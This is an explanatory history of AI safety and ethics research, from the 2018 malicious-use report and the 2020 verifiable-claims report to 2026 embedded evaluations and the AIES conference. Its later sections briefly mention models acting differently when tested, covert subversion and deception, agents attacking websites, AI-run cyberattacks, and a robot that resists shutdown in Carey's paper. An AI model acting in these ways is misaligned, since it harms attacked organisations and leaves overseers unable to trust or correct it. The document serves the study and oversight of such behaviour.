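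"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" left open whether attackers or defenders would gain more in the long run, since AI also helps defenders filter spam and detect malicious software. According to the report, defenders would do well where a solution was visible and somebody had a reason to pay for it, but would be worse at protecting people from manipulation. Governments and large companies would probably protect themselves first, while small firms, poorer states and individuals would depend on whatever defences became cheap.

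### Four recommendations and a question about openness

The recommendations are general, and the authors said that they wanted to start an investigation rather than propose detailed policy:

1. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers, and should avoid measures that hold back research unless the benefits justify them.
2. AI researchers should take seriously that their work is "dual-use", meaning that people can use it for good or harm. They should let possible misuse influence what they work on, and warn those affected when they foresee a harmful application.
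3. The field should borrow methods from areas with more experience of the problem, such as computer security. One is red teaming, in which experts attack their own organisation's systems to find the weak points.
4. More kinds of people should join the discussion, including civil society groups, ethicists, businesses and the general public.

The report's first two recommendations addressed a worry at the workshop that policymakers who did not understand the technology might write bad rules, and that researchers, afraid of damaging their field's reputation, might avoid the subject and leave policymakers even less informed.

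The report mostly raises questions about openness. It asks whether researchers in sensitive areas should assess the risks of a result before publishing it, and whether they could share some results only with organisations that have good security and ethical standards. It also asks whether a company could let customers use a system over the internet without giving them the code, so that it could limit the speed of use and ban harmful purposes. The report calls this central access, and the largest American laboratories now sell their best models this way.

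Each option has drawbacks. The less researchers publish, the more skill it takes to reproduce their work, which hinders honest scientists as well as criminals. Central access gives the provider more power, and a determined user may be able to copy a system by sending it many queries. "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" says secrecy is unlikely to stop well-funded attackers, who could steal code. It also warns companies against using fear of misuse as an excuse for commercial secrecy, and asks anyone restricting publication to give their reasons in public.

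### What the scope left out

The report covers only intentional harm, using technology that existed in 2018 or was plausible within five years. It therefore excludes algorithmic bias, which its scope statement describes as an unintentional form of misuse that had so far received more attention than deliberate attacks. It also excludes accidents, which were the main subject of AI safety research, as well as mass unemployment and the danger that competing developers would neglect safety.

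A workshop about bad actors had no obvious need for fairness researchers who measured the error rates of risk scores, or for safety researchers who studied badly specified rewards. Yet several of the safety researchers came, including Amodei, Viktoriya Krakovna and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, so the subject can explain only part of the absence of fairness researchers. The rest is probably because the safety institutes organising the workshop invited people they already knew.

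The scope statement's other reason, that bias already had more attention, makes sense for a single project, since researchers can often add more where few others are working. In the interview with Avin, Krakovna similarly said that fairness, privacy and unemployment had become mainstream subjects, so the Future of Life Institute could reserve its next grants for AGI safety. But if every project led by safety researchers leaves fairness to others, the two communities have little occasion to meet.

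In *Artificial Intelligence Risks*, a lecture he gave in Cambridge soon after the report came out, Avin (2018) divided AI risks into accidents and malicious use, each in the near or long term. Under this division, a biased risk score would have to count as a near-term accident, but the near-term accidents he listed, such as side effects and reward gaming, were ones safety researchers already studied.

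Intent is also hard to establish. In March 2018 the press was reporting that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had used data from millions of Facebook profiles. The interviewer asked Avin whether the report covered that case, and he was unsure. The companies might have meant harm, disregarded it, or found an advantage in a contest where persuasion is legitimate. Much of AI ethics concerns the second possibility, in which a company profits from a system and gives little thought to whom it hurts.

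Avinash's story shows what the excluded subject could have added. Suppose a city of one million people contains 100 who are planning violence, and the police system is right about 99.9% of people in either group. It will flag nearly all of the 100, along with about 1,000 others, so about ten of every eleven people it flags will be innocent. A fairness researcher would want to know who those 1,000 are and whether they come mostly from one part of town. This matters both when the government is malicious and when it merely trusts its software.

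Even so, the two communities could have worked together on the subjects of the political chapters, which describe states that use automated surveillance to suppress dissent, platforms that promote or bury content to influence their users, and propaganda aimed at individuals. Some people at the workshop thought the concentration of power in a few organisations was the biggest threat from AI, a view that many ethics researchers shared. The report mentions this view but excludes the subject because it is a systemic risk. In Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's terms, the report's treatment of bias was polite disengagement, since it acknowledged the subject and left it to others.

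### Reception and replies

Several of the institutions behind the report released it together. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) used the release to stress its own concern that computers are too insecure to be trusted with important machine learning systems. *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI* (Cussins, 2018) summarised the report favourably for the Future of Life Institute, which had helped fund it.

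The press liked the scenarios. *Why Artificial Intelligence Researchers Should Be More Paranoid* (2018), an article in Wired, called them an "unpleasant and sometimes lurid laundry list". TechRadar pointed out that the examples were mostly hypothetical. Vice gave a real example, deepfakes, which are videos in which software puts one person's face on another's body. People were using a free machine learning library to put actresses' faces into pornography. This deliberate misuse of openly published research was already harming the women in the videos, which made deepfakes a natural subject for both communities.

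Writing in The Guardian (2018), the columnist John Naughton grouped the report with the work of the research institute AI Now, calling the report "more in the same vein". He thought both were asking overdue questions about technology that a handful of companies controlled. The distinction between safety and ethics research apparently mattered less to him than to the people who chose the workshop's participants.

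Malik (2018) was more critical in *The Need for an Intelligent Debate About Artificial Intelligence*. He welcomed the focus on existing technology rather than superintelligence but thought the authors blamed AI for other failures. He argued that a robot could carry a bomb to a minister only if nobody checked the building for explosives, in which case a person could do the same. Terrorists had mostly turned to simple methods, such as driving cars into crowds. In his view, people believed fake news because society had fragmented, and better video software would not change that. He feared that the remedies, more surveillance and research reserved for a select few, could do as much damage as the threats.

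Malik was right that the robot adds little to what an assassin can already do. His argument is weaker against automated phishing, which is dangerous because of its scale. No gang could write a million personal letters by hand. He also treated a question the authors had raised about research as a proposal. Still, they had suggested sharing some results only among trusted organisations, and somebody would have to choose those organisations.

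Avin apologised in the interview for the report's gloomy tone and said that nearly all its authors were fairly or very optimistic about AI. He compared it to a report written at the start of the age of electricity about how many people electricity would kill. Such a report would have made sad reading, but it would have helped engineers make electricity safer. He did not expect heavy-handed regulation, because AI, like electricity, has too many good uses.

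Allan Dafoe, who co-wrote the report, later examined the case for openness with Toby Shevlane in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). They concluded that publication probably helps defenders less in AI than in computer security. As Avin had remarked, nobody can download a patch for human psychology. Their conclusion supports caution about publishing, but it also complicates the report's third recommendation, because practices borrowed from computer security may be a poor fit for AI. They discussed only security, and noted that most other effects of scientific openness are good.

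### The five-year outlook

The five-year period the report covered ended in February 2023. Its authors did not present the scenarios as firm forecasts, but they expected attempts at malicious use to grow as AI spread. Clark told E-Commerce Times to expect more propaganda and more convincing fake images and video.

Much of the strongest evidence comes from after that date. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to try to break into about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. The company estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work. The report described this kind of expansion of existing threats, in which software replaces skilled labour.

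Test results are consistent with this. *The Mind at the Frontier* (2026), an essay on Clark's newsletter, cites research that measured how far AI systems could get through a 32-step cyberattack. The average rose from 1.7 steps in August 2024 to 9.8 in February 2026, and the best attempt reached 22. These figures don't measure how often criminals use these systems.

Scams and impersonation were also the largest group of incidents added to the AI Incident Database in mid-2026. That fits the report's prediction that people would be harder to protect than computers, though victims and journalists may notice scams more easily than computer break-ins.

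The report was less accurate about the kind of system attackers would use. Most of its scenarios involve tools built for one purpose, such as a program that profiles victims. Only the conclusion, which looks beyond the report's five-year horizon, considers powerful general systems with a "just add your own goals" property, which people with little expertise could turn to harmful ends. That description fits the coding tool of 2025 better than any of the scenarios do.

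General systems also make it harder to distinguish misuse from accident. The agents that targeted Epoch AI's website in October 2026 did so during a company's tests, and apparently nobody had wanted them to. The report's scope would exclude that case for the same reason it excluded bias.

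## The 2019 workshop and the report on verifiable claims

In April 2019, 35 people met in San Francisco to discuss what could give outsiders good reason to trust AI developers. They included Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and Peter Eckersley, who had all attended the Oxford workshop. Brundage now worked at OpenAI. A year later, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) made ten recommendations for testing what developers say about their systems. The report covered bias, which the 2018 report had left out, as well as safety, security and privacy.

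By then more than 80 organisations, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had published ethical principles for AI. Outsiders usually could not tell whether a company followed its principles, and critics accused some companies of "ethics washing". Brundage and colleagues compared the situation with air travel, where passengers rely on laws, technology and safety institutions rather than on the manufacturer's publicity.

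### Who came and who wrote

Some of the report's eventual authors organised the workshop, and their acknowledgements mention no funder. They started from a white paper that identified several parts of the problem, such as outside audits, secure computer chips and ways to train AI without exposing private data. They then invited experts on each part. Brundage and colleagues describe no vote like the one in Oxford. They gave most space to mechanisms that they knew well and for which the workshop had found useful next steps.

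Five people led the writing: Brundage and Gretchen Krueger of OpenAI, Avin and Haydn Belfield of CSER, and Jasmine Wang of Mila, a research institute in Montreal. Fourteen of the 35 attendees became authors, along with 45 other people. Specialists drafted the passages on their own subjects, and outside reviewers commented on particular parts, but the report as a whole had no formal peer review. Partly because of the reviewers' comments, the leaders kept narrowing the subject, from trust in AI development to claims that outsiders can check.

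Authorship meant that a person had contributed ideas, writing, research or review. It implied endorsement of the whole text only for the five leaders. As with the 2018 report, this allowed the report to make specific proposals, but it made a long list of authors weaker evidence of agreement.

The table counts each author once, under the first institution listed. Ten of the 59 had also written the 2018 report.

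| Institution | Authors |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 10 |
| Google | 5 |
| Other companies (Intel, Adelard and Remedy.AI) | 3 |
| Future of Humanity Institute, CSER, Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and Stanford Centre for AI Safety | 9 |
| Policy research centres (CSET, RAND and the Center for a New American Security) | 7 |
| Partnership on AI | 3 |
| Universities and other academic institutes | 22 |

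Very few of these people worked mainly on fairness or accountability. An exact count is impossible because the author list gives institutions rather than research fields, but none of the listed institutions specialised in those subjects in the way that AI Now and Data & Society did. Two authors had written directly relevant work that the report cites. JB Rubinovitz had proposed paying people to find bias in AI systems, and Jingying Yang of the Partnership on AI had written with the accountability researcher Deborah Raji about documenting machine learning systems.

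More ethics researchers attended the workshop than wrote the report, so they influenced the text mostly as attendees and reviewers. Joshua Kroll, who had published on how to hold algorithms accountable, and William Isaac, who had studied racial bias in predictive policing, both attended but were not authors. Isaac commented on a draft, as did Rumman Chowdhury and Madeleine Clare Elish, who also worked on accountability.

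Brundage and colleagues acknowledged that several groups were under-represented at the workshop. Fewer than a third of the participants were women, and women of colour were especially under-represented, although many had relevant expertise. The workshop also needed more people from low-income communities and people with disabilities. The leaders tried to recruit authors with complementary expertise afterwards, but said they had not covered every aspect of trust.

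### A claim that an outsider can test

A verifiable claim is a falsifiable statement about an AI system or its development for which people can produce evidence and arguments, though not necessarily proof. A promise to act in society's interests is too broad to check as it stands, but a company can show whether it followed a published rule on using customers' data.

Brundage and colleagues recommended organising the evidence with Claims, Arguments, Evidence, a method from the nuclear, aviation and defence industries. The developer states a claim about the system, presents evidence such as test results or design records, and argues why the evidence supports the claim. An auditor can then challenge whichever part looks weakest, including anything the developer has assumed.

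The table applies the method to two invented systems, a risk score for defendants and a warehouse robot.

| | A fairness claim | A safety claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Among people who face no new charges, the shares of Black and white defendants labelled high risk differ by less than 5 percentage points | The robot fails to stop on command less than once in 1,000 times |
| Evidence | Records of 2,000 such people in each group: the tool labelled 500 Black defendants (25%) and 460 white defendants (23%) high risk | 3,000 stop commands in tests, with no failures |
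| Argument | The gap is 2 points, with a margin of sampling error of about 2.6, so the true gap is very probably below 5 | A robot that failed once in 1,000 times would have only about a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 tests |
| Assumption | The people in the records resemble those whom courts will score next | The tests resemble conditions in the warehouse |

In both cases the developer holds the records, chooses the tests, and gains if people believe the claim. An outside auditor needs access to the data and the exact version in use, and the freedom to run tests the developer didn't choose. For example, the auditor might recalculate the risk score's error rates in another county, or tell the robot to stop while it is carrying a heavy load on a wet floor.

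This is why the subject suited both communities. A fairness researcher and a safety researcher could disagree about which system was more dangerous and still want the same access, though for different reasons. Critics of ethics washing wanted to hold companies to their stated principles. People who worried about a race between developers hoped that a company would be less tempted to cut corners if it could verify that its competitors were being careful.

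### The ten recommendations

Brundage and colleagues sorted their proposals by whether they depended mainly on institutions, software or hardware.

| Group | Mechanism | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions | Third-party auditing | A coalition should set up a task force on how to conduct and fund audits |
| | Red teaming | Developers should attack their own systems to find weaknesses, and share their methods |
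| | Bias and safety bounties | Developers should try paying outsiders who find faults |
| | Incident sharing | Developers should disclose more about failures |
| Software | Audit trails | Standards bodies should set record-keeping requirements for safety-critical AI |
| | Interpretability | Developers and funders should support research into how models reach their outputs |
| | Privacy-preserving machine learning | Developers should build, share and use tools that protect data and models |
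| Hardware | Secure hardware | Industry and universities should develop security features for AI chips |
| | Compute measurement | At least one laboratory should account in detail for the computing power behind a project |
| | Academic computing | Governments should fund computing power for researchers who check companies' claims |

Auditing was the most general of the ten mechanisms, because an auditor could also assess how well a company did its red teaming or kept its records. If a company has good reasons to keep code, personal data or dangerous methods from the public, it can show them to an independent auditor under secure conditions, and the auditor can report whether the company's claims are accurate. Brundage and colleagues described several possible arrangements: an independent body with government-backed power to impose penalties, audits by government agencies, audits by private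 experts, and internal audits with some of the results made public. They did not choose one, but they thought private auditors should complement regulation rather than replace it.

Brundage and colleagues also left open who should pay for audits. An auditor who depends on a company's fees has a reason to please it, though in finance, concern for reputation helps to keep auditors honest. One proposal was a "regulatory market", in which a government sets the outcome it wants, such as a certain level of safety, and private bodies compete to design the oversight that achieves it. Brundage and colleagues also considered licensing AI auditors, but doubted that one licence could cover such a varied field.

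The 2018 report had also recommended red teaming. Few developers had enough specialists, so Brundage and colleagues suggested a community of red teamers from different organisations, which could give small companies expertise they could not afford alone. But if everyone learned the same methods, they might all miss the same weakness and feel safer than they should. The passage on red teaming dealt with safety and security because those were its authors' fields.

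**Bias and safety bounties** adapt a practice from computer security, where companies pay outsiders who report flaws. Journalists, civil society groups and academics had found much of the known bias in AI systems without being paid this way. A bounty would give more people a reason to look and a legal way to report what they found. The company would have to set payments by severity, decide who would judge the reports and say when it would disclose them.

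A programmer can often fix an ordinary software flaw with a few lines of code, whereas a biased model may need new data or may have no ready fix. Brundage and colleagues argued that a company should sometimes pay for reports of such problems anyway, because users benefit from an accurate account of a system's faults. They warned that badly designed rewards could draw people into less useful work, and that a bounty that attracted few reports would be weak evidence of safety.

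**Audit trails** are logs of how people built and tested a system and what it did in use, such as the data on an aircraft's flight recorder. If a self-driving car hit a cyclist, investigators with a good log could find out which version of the software was running, what the car's sensors had detected and whether engineers had tested the system in similar light. Standards for nuclear power and other industries already specified such records, but AI had no equivalent. More complete logs cost more to keep, and a log is of little use if the company can alter it. Brundage and colleagues also wanted standards bodies to publish the requirements for audit trails free of charge.

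**Compute measurement** records how much computing power a developer uses and for what. An auditor could use it to find work that a company had not disclosed. For example, a company with 1,000 chips has 30,000 chip-days available in a 30-day month. If it reports using 18,000 on the project under audit, the auditor can ask what happened to the other 12,000. The chips may have been idle, doing unrelated work, or training an undisclosed model.

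Laboratories had no standard way to calculate these figures. Operations on 8-bit numbers need less hardware than operations on 64-bit numbers, so simply counting operations can mislead. A project may also start from a model that somebody else trained, and its developers have to decide whether to count that training. Brundage and colleagues wanted one thorough trial to find out whether a common standard was practical, but did not propose making such detailed reports compulsory.

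The remaining software and hardware proposals had similar purposes. Interpretability research could help an auditor see why a model rejected a loan, but a plausible but wrong explanation might create undeserved trust in the system. Federated learning trains a model across many phones or hospitals without collecting their raw data in one place. A secure enclave, an isolated area of a computer, can protect data even from someone who has broken into the rest of the machine. Publicly funded computing would let academics rebuild or test large systems that only companies could otherwise afford to run.

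### What a true claim leaves open

An auditor can confirm that a system meets a standard, but not that the standard is the right one. In the invented example, the developer chose to equalise one kind of error, which usually means sacrificing calibration, as Kleinberg and colleagues had proved. An auditor could check the developer's numbers but could not settle which measure of fairness the courts should use.

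Verification may also fail to address objections to using a system at all. Even if an audit found that a police force's facial recognition worked equally well for every racial group, Access Now, which wanted a ban on biometric mass surveillance, would have no reason to withdraw its objection. Ochigame had objected to the Partnership's requirements for risk scores on similar grounds.

Brundage and colleagues conceded much of this. They wrote that a developer's trustworthiness also depends on its values, on how much affected communities take part in its decisions, and on whether people outside the company have any recourse. They noted that Western academics and company employees had written many of the existing principles. They argued in their defence that better evidence lets critics make more precise demands, even if it cannot settle what to value.

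Brundage and colleagues expected difficulties even where people agreed on the values. Narrow properties, such as whether a robot stops on command, are easier to check than the broad ones people care about most, such as whether it is safe. There may also be little demand for checks, because customers often choose convenience over their stated concerns. And if a check proves a company's claim false, the people harmed by the system may lack the power to make the company change the system. They concluded that regulation would be necessary.

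### Bounties, records and computing power

Companies later ran the kind of bounty pilots that Brundage and colleagues had wanted. In 2021 Twitter offered prizes for finding harm in software it had used to crop users' photographs. The winner showed that the software favoured faces that looked slim, young and light-skinned. Chowdhury, who had commented on a draft of the 2020 report, led the Twitter team responsible for the contest. Twitter had largely stopped using the software by then, so it risked little by inviting criticism. The team was laid off after Elon Musk bought the company in 2022. In 2024 Anthropic offered a safety bounty of up to $15,000 for a method that would reliably defeat a model's safeguards. It is hard to credit the report alone for these bounties, because Rubinovitz had proposed bias bounties in 2018 and security companies had used bounties for years.

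The same caution applies to incident sharing, since the Partnership on AI had already started building the AI Incident Database. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs and developers of general-purpose models to document the computing power used in training. This documentation goes to regulators rather than the public. In 2026 Anthropic still listed computing and training information among the commercially sensitive facts it could not publish.

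### The auditors move in

Outside evaluation of the most capable models grew slowly. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, which it released in 2023. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release is inadequate. A model can cause harm inside the company long before then, and much of the risk depends on how the company monitors it. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently.

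In February and March 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave it access to its most capable internal models. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument about the risk of its models automating research, and promised a further review if Anthropic's final wording changed in ways that affected METR's opinion. This process is close to what Brundage and colleagues had proposed, in which a developer argues for a claim and an outsider assesses the argument.

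AI companies made larger promises after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", and Anthropic made a similar commitment. At the end of the month Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a White House accord. Mascellino (2026) described it in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

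Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team would have employee-like access. Anthropic said evaluators should own no shares in the company they assess. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require some redactions.

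The first results showed how much redactions can matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR could disclose the redactions and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers knew how much they had to take on trust but could not check the reasoning themselves.

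OpenAI's arrangements were narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside the company for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the claims they will test:

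- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion, meaning covert work against their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

These claims are falsifiable in the 2020 report's sense, though some are far easier to disprove than to confirm. A single attempt at subversion would refute the third claim, but assessors who find none may have missed one.

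OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships.

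Goodfire's role looks less like an audit. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thought the work resembled a contract for technical help. Goodfire may make models safer this way, but a consultant who helps improve a system is in a weaker position to certify it.

On 3 December, the government's AI task force and the six companies set an end-of-month deadline for hiring outside auditors, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) reported January dates for standards on internal controls and for board reviews in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The accord is nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Of the arrangements that Brundage and colleagues described,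 the companies have adopted audits by private experts, but no regulator can punish a company for failing one.

The 2020 report anticipated much of this, but there is little evidence that it was the cause. The companies' promises came more than six years after the workshop's proposals took shape, and soon after a serious incident. The stronger connection is through two of the report's authors. Elizabeth Barnes founded METR, and Brundage founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which campaigns for audits of leading AI companies. They may have taken their ideas from the workshop, or they may have been interested in the subject in 2019 because they already held those ideas.

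The 2020 report proposed auditing fairness and safety claims in the same way, but the assessments at OpenAI are about safety. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, for example, describes a six-week review of how well the company tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Fairness audits developed elsewhere, partly through law. Since 2023, New York City has enforced a rule requiring employers that use automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditors compare how often a tool selects people of different sexes and races, which they can do without working inside an AI laboratory.

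## The AAAI/ACM conference on AI, ethics and society

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) founded the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). More than 300 people registered for the first one, in February 2018. The workshops in Oxford and San Francisco had been invitation-only, but anyone could submit a paper to AIES, and volunteer reviewers chose among the submissions. Existential-risk researchers helped to organise and pay for the first conference, but few of that year's papers were about safety, and the share of safety papers has changed little since.

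### Who designed it

Walsh's *AI, Ethics, and Society* (2017) collects the papers from a workshop that AAAI held under that name in February 2017. ACM SIGAI's *New Conference* (2017) announced AIES on 20 September 2017, with submissions due by the end of October. The first AIES took place in New Orleans, just before AAAI's much larger annual meeting, and sold out, according to *1st AAAI/ACM Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Society* (2018), a look back in an ACM newsletter.

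The first call for papers for the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) listed 12 topics. Three were close to the interests of safety researchers: value alignment, human-level AI and "controlling AI". Fairness and transparency appeared together on one line.

AIES's *Program Guide* (2018) lists the organisers and sponsors. The conference had one programme chair each for AI, law, jobs and philosophy. The philosophy chair was Huw Price, academic director of both CSER and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The 44-member programme committee, which reviewed papers, included Shahar Avin of CSER, Viktoriya Krakovna of the Future of Life Institute and Stuart Russell. Two of the six sponsors, the Future of Life Institute and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, worked on threats to civilisation. The others were DeepMind's ethics unit, IBM, the accountancy firm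 PricewaterhouseCoopers and Tulane University. Sponsorship paid for students, speakers and social events and kept fees down.

The Partnership on AI had at least as strong a presence. Its directors Francesca Rossi and Jason Furman were programme chairs, Subbarao Kambhampati sat on the steering committee, and Carol Rose gave an invited talk on civil rights. The Partnership also paid for the best paper prize.

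The conference opened with a public panel on "the advent and consequences of superhuman intelligence", but its description was mostly about bias, regulation and lost jobs. Existential-risk researchers were therefore one of several groups that had a real part in the design.

### Shutdown, races and contracts

Ryan Carey's 2018 paper *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* examined whether a robot would let people switch it off. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a form of value learning from Russell's group at Berkeley, the robot starts out unsure of a person's goal. An order to stop is evidence that the robot's plan is bad, so it has a reason to obey.

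Carey showed that a programming error can remove that reason. Suppose the programmers of a household robot allow for two possible goals, a clean floor and a tidy desk, and forget that the owner also wants the cat unharmed. If carrying on serves both goals better than stopping, the robot will treat an order to stop as the owner's mistake. Carey argued for looking at designs in which obedience depends on one small part that engineers can verify, rather than on the whole model being correct.

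*An AI Race: Rhetoric and Risks*, by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, shared the 2018 best paper prize with a paper on explaining what learning agents do. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that talk of a race for AI supremacy is dangerous even if nobody is racing, because it discourages cooperation and careful debate. Such talk might also start a real race, which would tempt developers to neglect safety. They wanted researchers to promote AI as a shared project instead.

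In 2019 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compared alignment to contract law in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. Neither a contract nor a reward can cover every situation, but law and custom fill the gaps in contracts. A removal worker paid by the box, for example, knows not to break down a locked door to reach one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield proposed that alignment researchers study how to build machines that can fill gaps in the same way. Of the three papers, theirs comes closest to critical bridging, because it makes an engineering problem depend on the social institutions that ethics researchers emphasise. Gillian Hadfield was also that year's programme chair for law and policy, and AIES's *Call for Papers* lists OpenAI among her affiliations.

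The timetable did less to bring the communities together. AIES's 2018 schedule, *Sessions (Preliminary)*, put an hour on value alignment just before an hour on bias and fairness, in the same room and with the same chair, so the audience could hear both. But each hour ended with a panel of only that session's speakers, so speakers from the two sessions didn't answer questions together. Carey shared a panel with people who worked on moral norms and robot navigation.

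The 2019 conference no longer had a value alignment session, according to AIES's *Program Guide* (2019), but alignment papers appeared in sessions called "Norms and Explanations" and "Social Science Models for AI". The roboticist Anca Dragan also gave an invited talk on how people and robots can work out a robot's objective together. Papers on fairness filled one session and much of another. The best student paper, *Actionable Auditing* by Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, found that companies publicly named for biased facial analysis software had since made it more accurate.

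### Comparing 2018 with 2025

The number of submissions rose from 162 in 2018 to 748 in 2025, according to AIES's *Program Guide* (2025). The table compares the 61 papers in AIES's *Accepted Papers* for 2018 with the 237 different titles in the 2025 guide, leaving out student posters. It sorts them by title alone, using this rule:

- **Safety:** the title concerns alignment, control, accidents, safeguards against harmful output, a race to build AI, or AI safety as a field.
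- **Both:** the title joins one of those subjects to an ethical question, such as whose values a system should follow.
- **Ethics and other subjects:** everything else, including fairness, privacy, law, jobs and attempts to program moral reasoning.

| | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 3 (5%) | 7 (3%) |
| Both | 2 (3%) | 9 (4%) |
| Ethics and other subjects | 56 (92%) | 221 (93%) |

The three safety papers of 2018 were Carey's, the one on AI races, and one by Matthijs Maas on regulating for "normal AI accidents". Of the two papers in the middle row, one was about the rights of service robots and the other about an algorithm for matching kidney donors with patients. The seven safety papers of 2025 included two on guardrails that block unwanted model output, one on "jailbreaks" that defeat such safeguards, and one on whether AI agents drift from their assigned goals.

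By this count, safety papers made up 8% of the total in 2018, including those in the middle row, and 7% in 2025. One fewer safety paper in 2018 would have made the shares almost equal. By the same rule, only three or four of the 69 papers in AIES's *Accepted Papers* for 2019 were about safety, so the share did not decline steadily.

Including borderline papers does show a fall, from 11 of 61 papers (18%) in 2018 to 26 of 237 (11%) in 2025. The six borderline papers from 2018 were the other three in the value alignment session and one each on AI strategy, reward design and the dangers of ethical robots. The ten from 2025 were about recording incidents and harms, security, interpreting models' inner workings, and sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. But three of the six from 2018 were included because of their session's label, and they were about moral norms, preferences and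 robots moving politely among people. They are weak evidence that AIES once published much more work on controlling powerful systems.

Titles can also mislead. *Ethical Challenges in Data-Driven Dialogue Systems*, from 2018, counts as ethics here but discusses safety alongside bias and privacy.

The papers that joined the two subjects did change. Most of the nine in 2025 were about whose values a language model should reflect and who should decide. One was a proposal to decentralise alignment, and another was a study of public deliberation about how models should analyse political videos. A discussion session was titled "Alignment with Whom?" The topic combined a safety problem, alignment, with a question typical of ethics researchers, and it had more space on the programme than Carey's question about shutdown.

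### What changed around the papers

The organisers and funders changed more clearly than the papers did. Both existential-risk sponsors returned in 2019. The Wikipedia article *AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* has an incomplete list of sponsors for 2025, which includes the US National Science Foundation, Google, Lenovo and IBM Research but neither existential-risk sponsor. Sponsors' money paid for travel and fees, so losing those two sponsors would have affected who could afford to attend more than which papers reviewers accepted.

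By 2026, none of the conference's chairs were from an existential-risk organisation. AIES's *Organizing Committee* (2026) lists Virginia Dignum and Petter Ericson of Umeå University in Sweden as conference chairs. The programme chairs were Aylin Caliskan, who studies bias in AI, the philosopher Matthew Liao and the policy researcher Daniel Schiff. Dignum and Liao had both reviewed papers in 2018, so the change in leadership was partly a shift among founding members.

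The programme committee grew from 44 people to 690 by 2025. For 2026 the organisers invited volunteers to nominate themselves. One invitation, *AIES 2026 invites PC members!*, went to AoIR's mailing list for internet researchers and included the question "Who decides what counts as progress in AI, Ethics, and Society?" Recruiting from this list would bring in more social scientists, but the organisers may also have advertised to safety researchers.

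The 2026 call, AIES's *9th AAAI Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* (2026), especially encouraged work "grounded in real-world AI deployments and institutional settings". A mathematical paper about a hypothetical robot, like Carey's, would fit that description poorly. The list of topics no longer included human-level AI, but it did include "critique, resistance, and refusal". Four of the 30 topics still concerned safety, control or alignment. One of these, scalable oversight, means supervising AI systems whose work is too extensive or too difficult for people to check directly. It is more specialised than any safety topic in the 2018 call, so the organisers were still open to safety research.

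Fairness research did not crowd out safety research either. Titles containing some form of "fair", "bias" or "discrimination" made up 12 of 61 papers in 2018 (20%), 18 of 69 in 2019 (26%) and 37 of 237 in 2025 (16%). The programme grew mainly through papers on other topics, such as health care, hiring, chatbot companions and the EU's AI Act.

Safety researchers' habit of publishing elsewhere, often as preprints or web posts, probably better explains the small numbers. Safety research expanded greatly between 2018 and 2025, so its share of the AIES programme should have risen if researchers had kept submitting the same proportion of their work. In 2018 and 2019, authors could present a paper already published at a machine learning conference if only a one-page abstract appeared in the AIES proceedings. The 2026 rules allowed authors to submit work they had already posted online but excluded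 papers already published at another conference, which made it harder for alignment researchers to publish first for machine learning colleagues and then present the same results to lawyers and philosophers.

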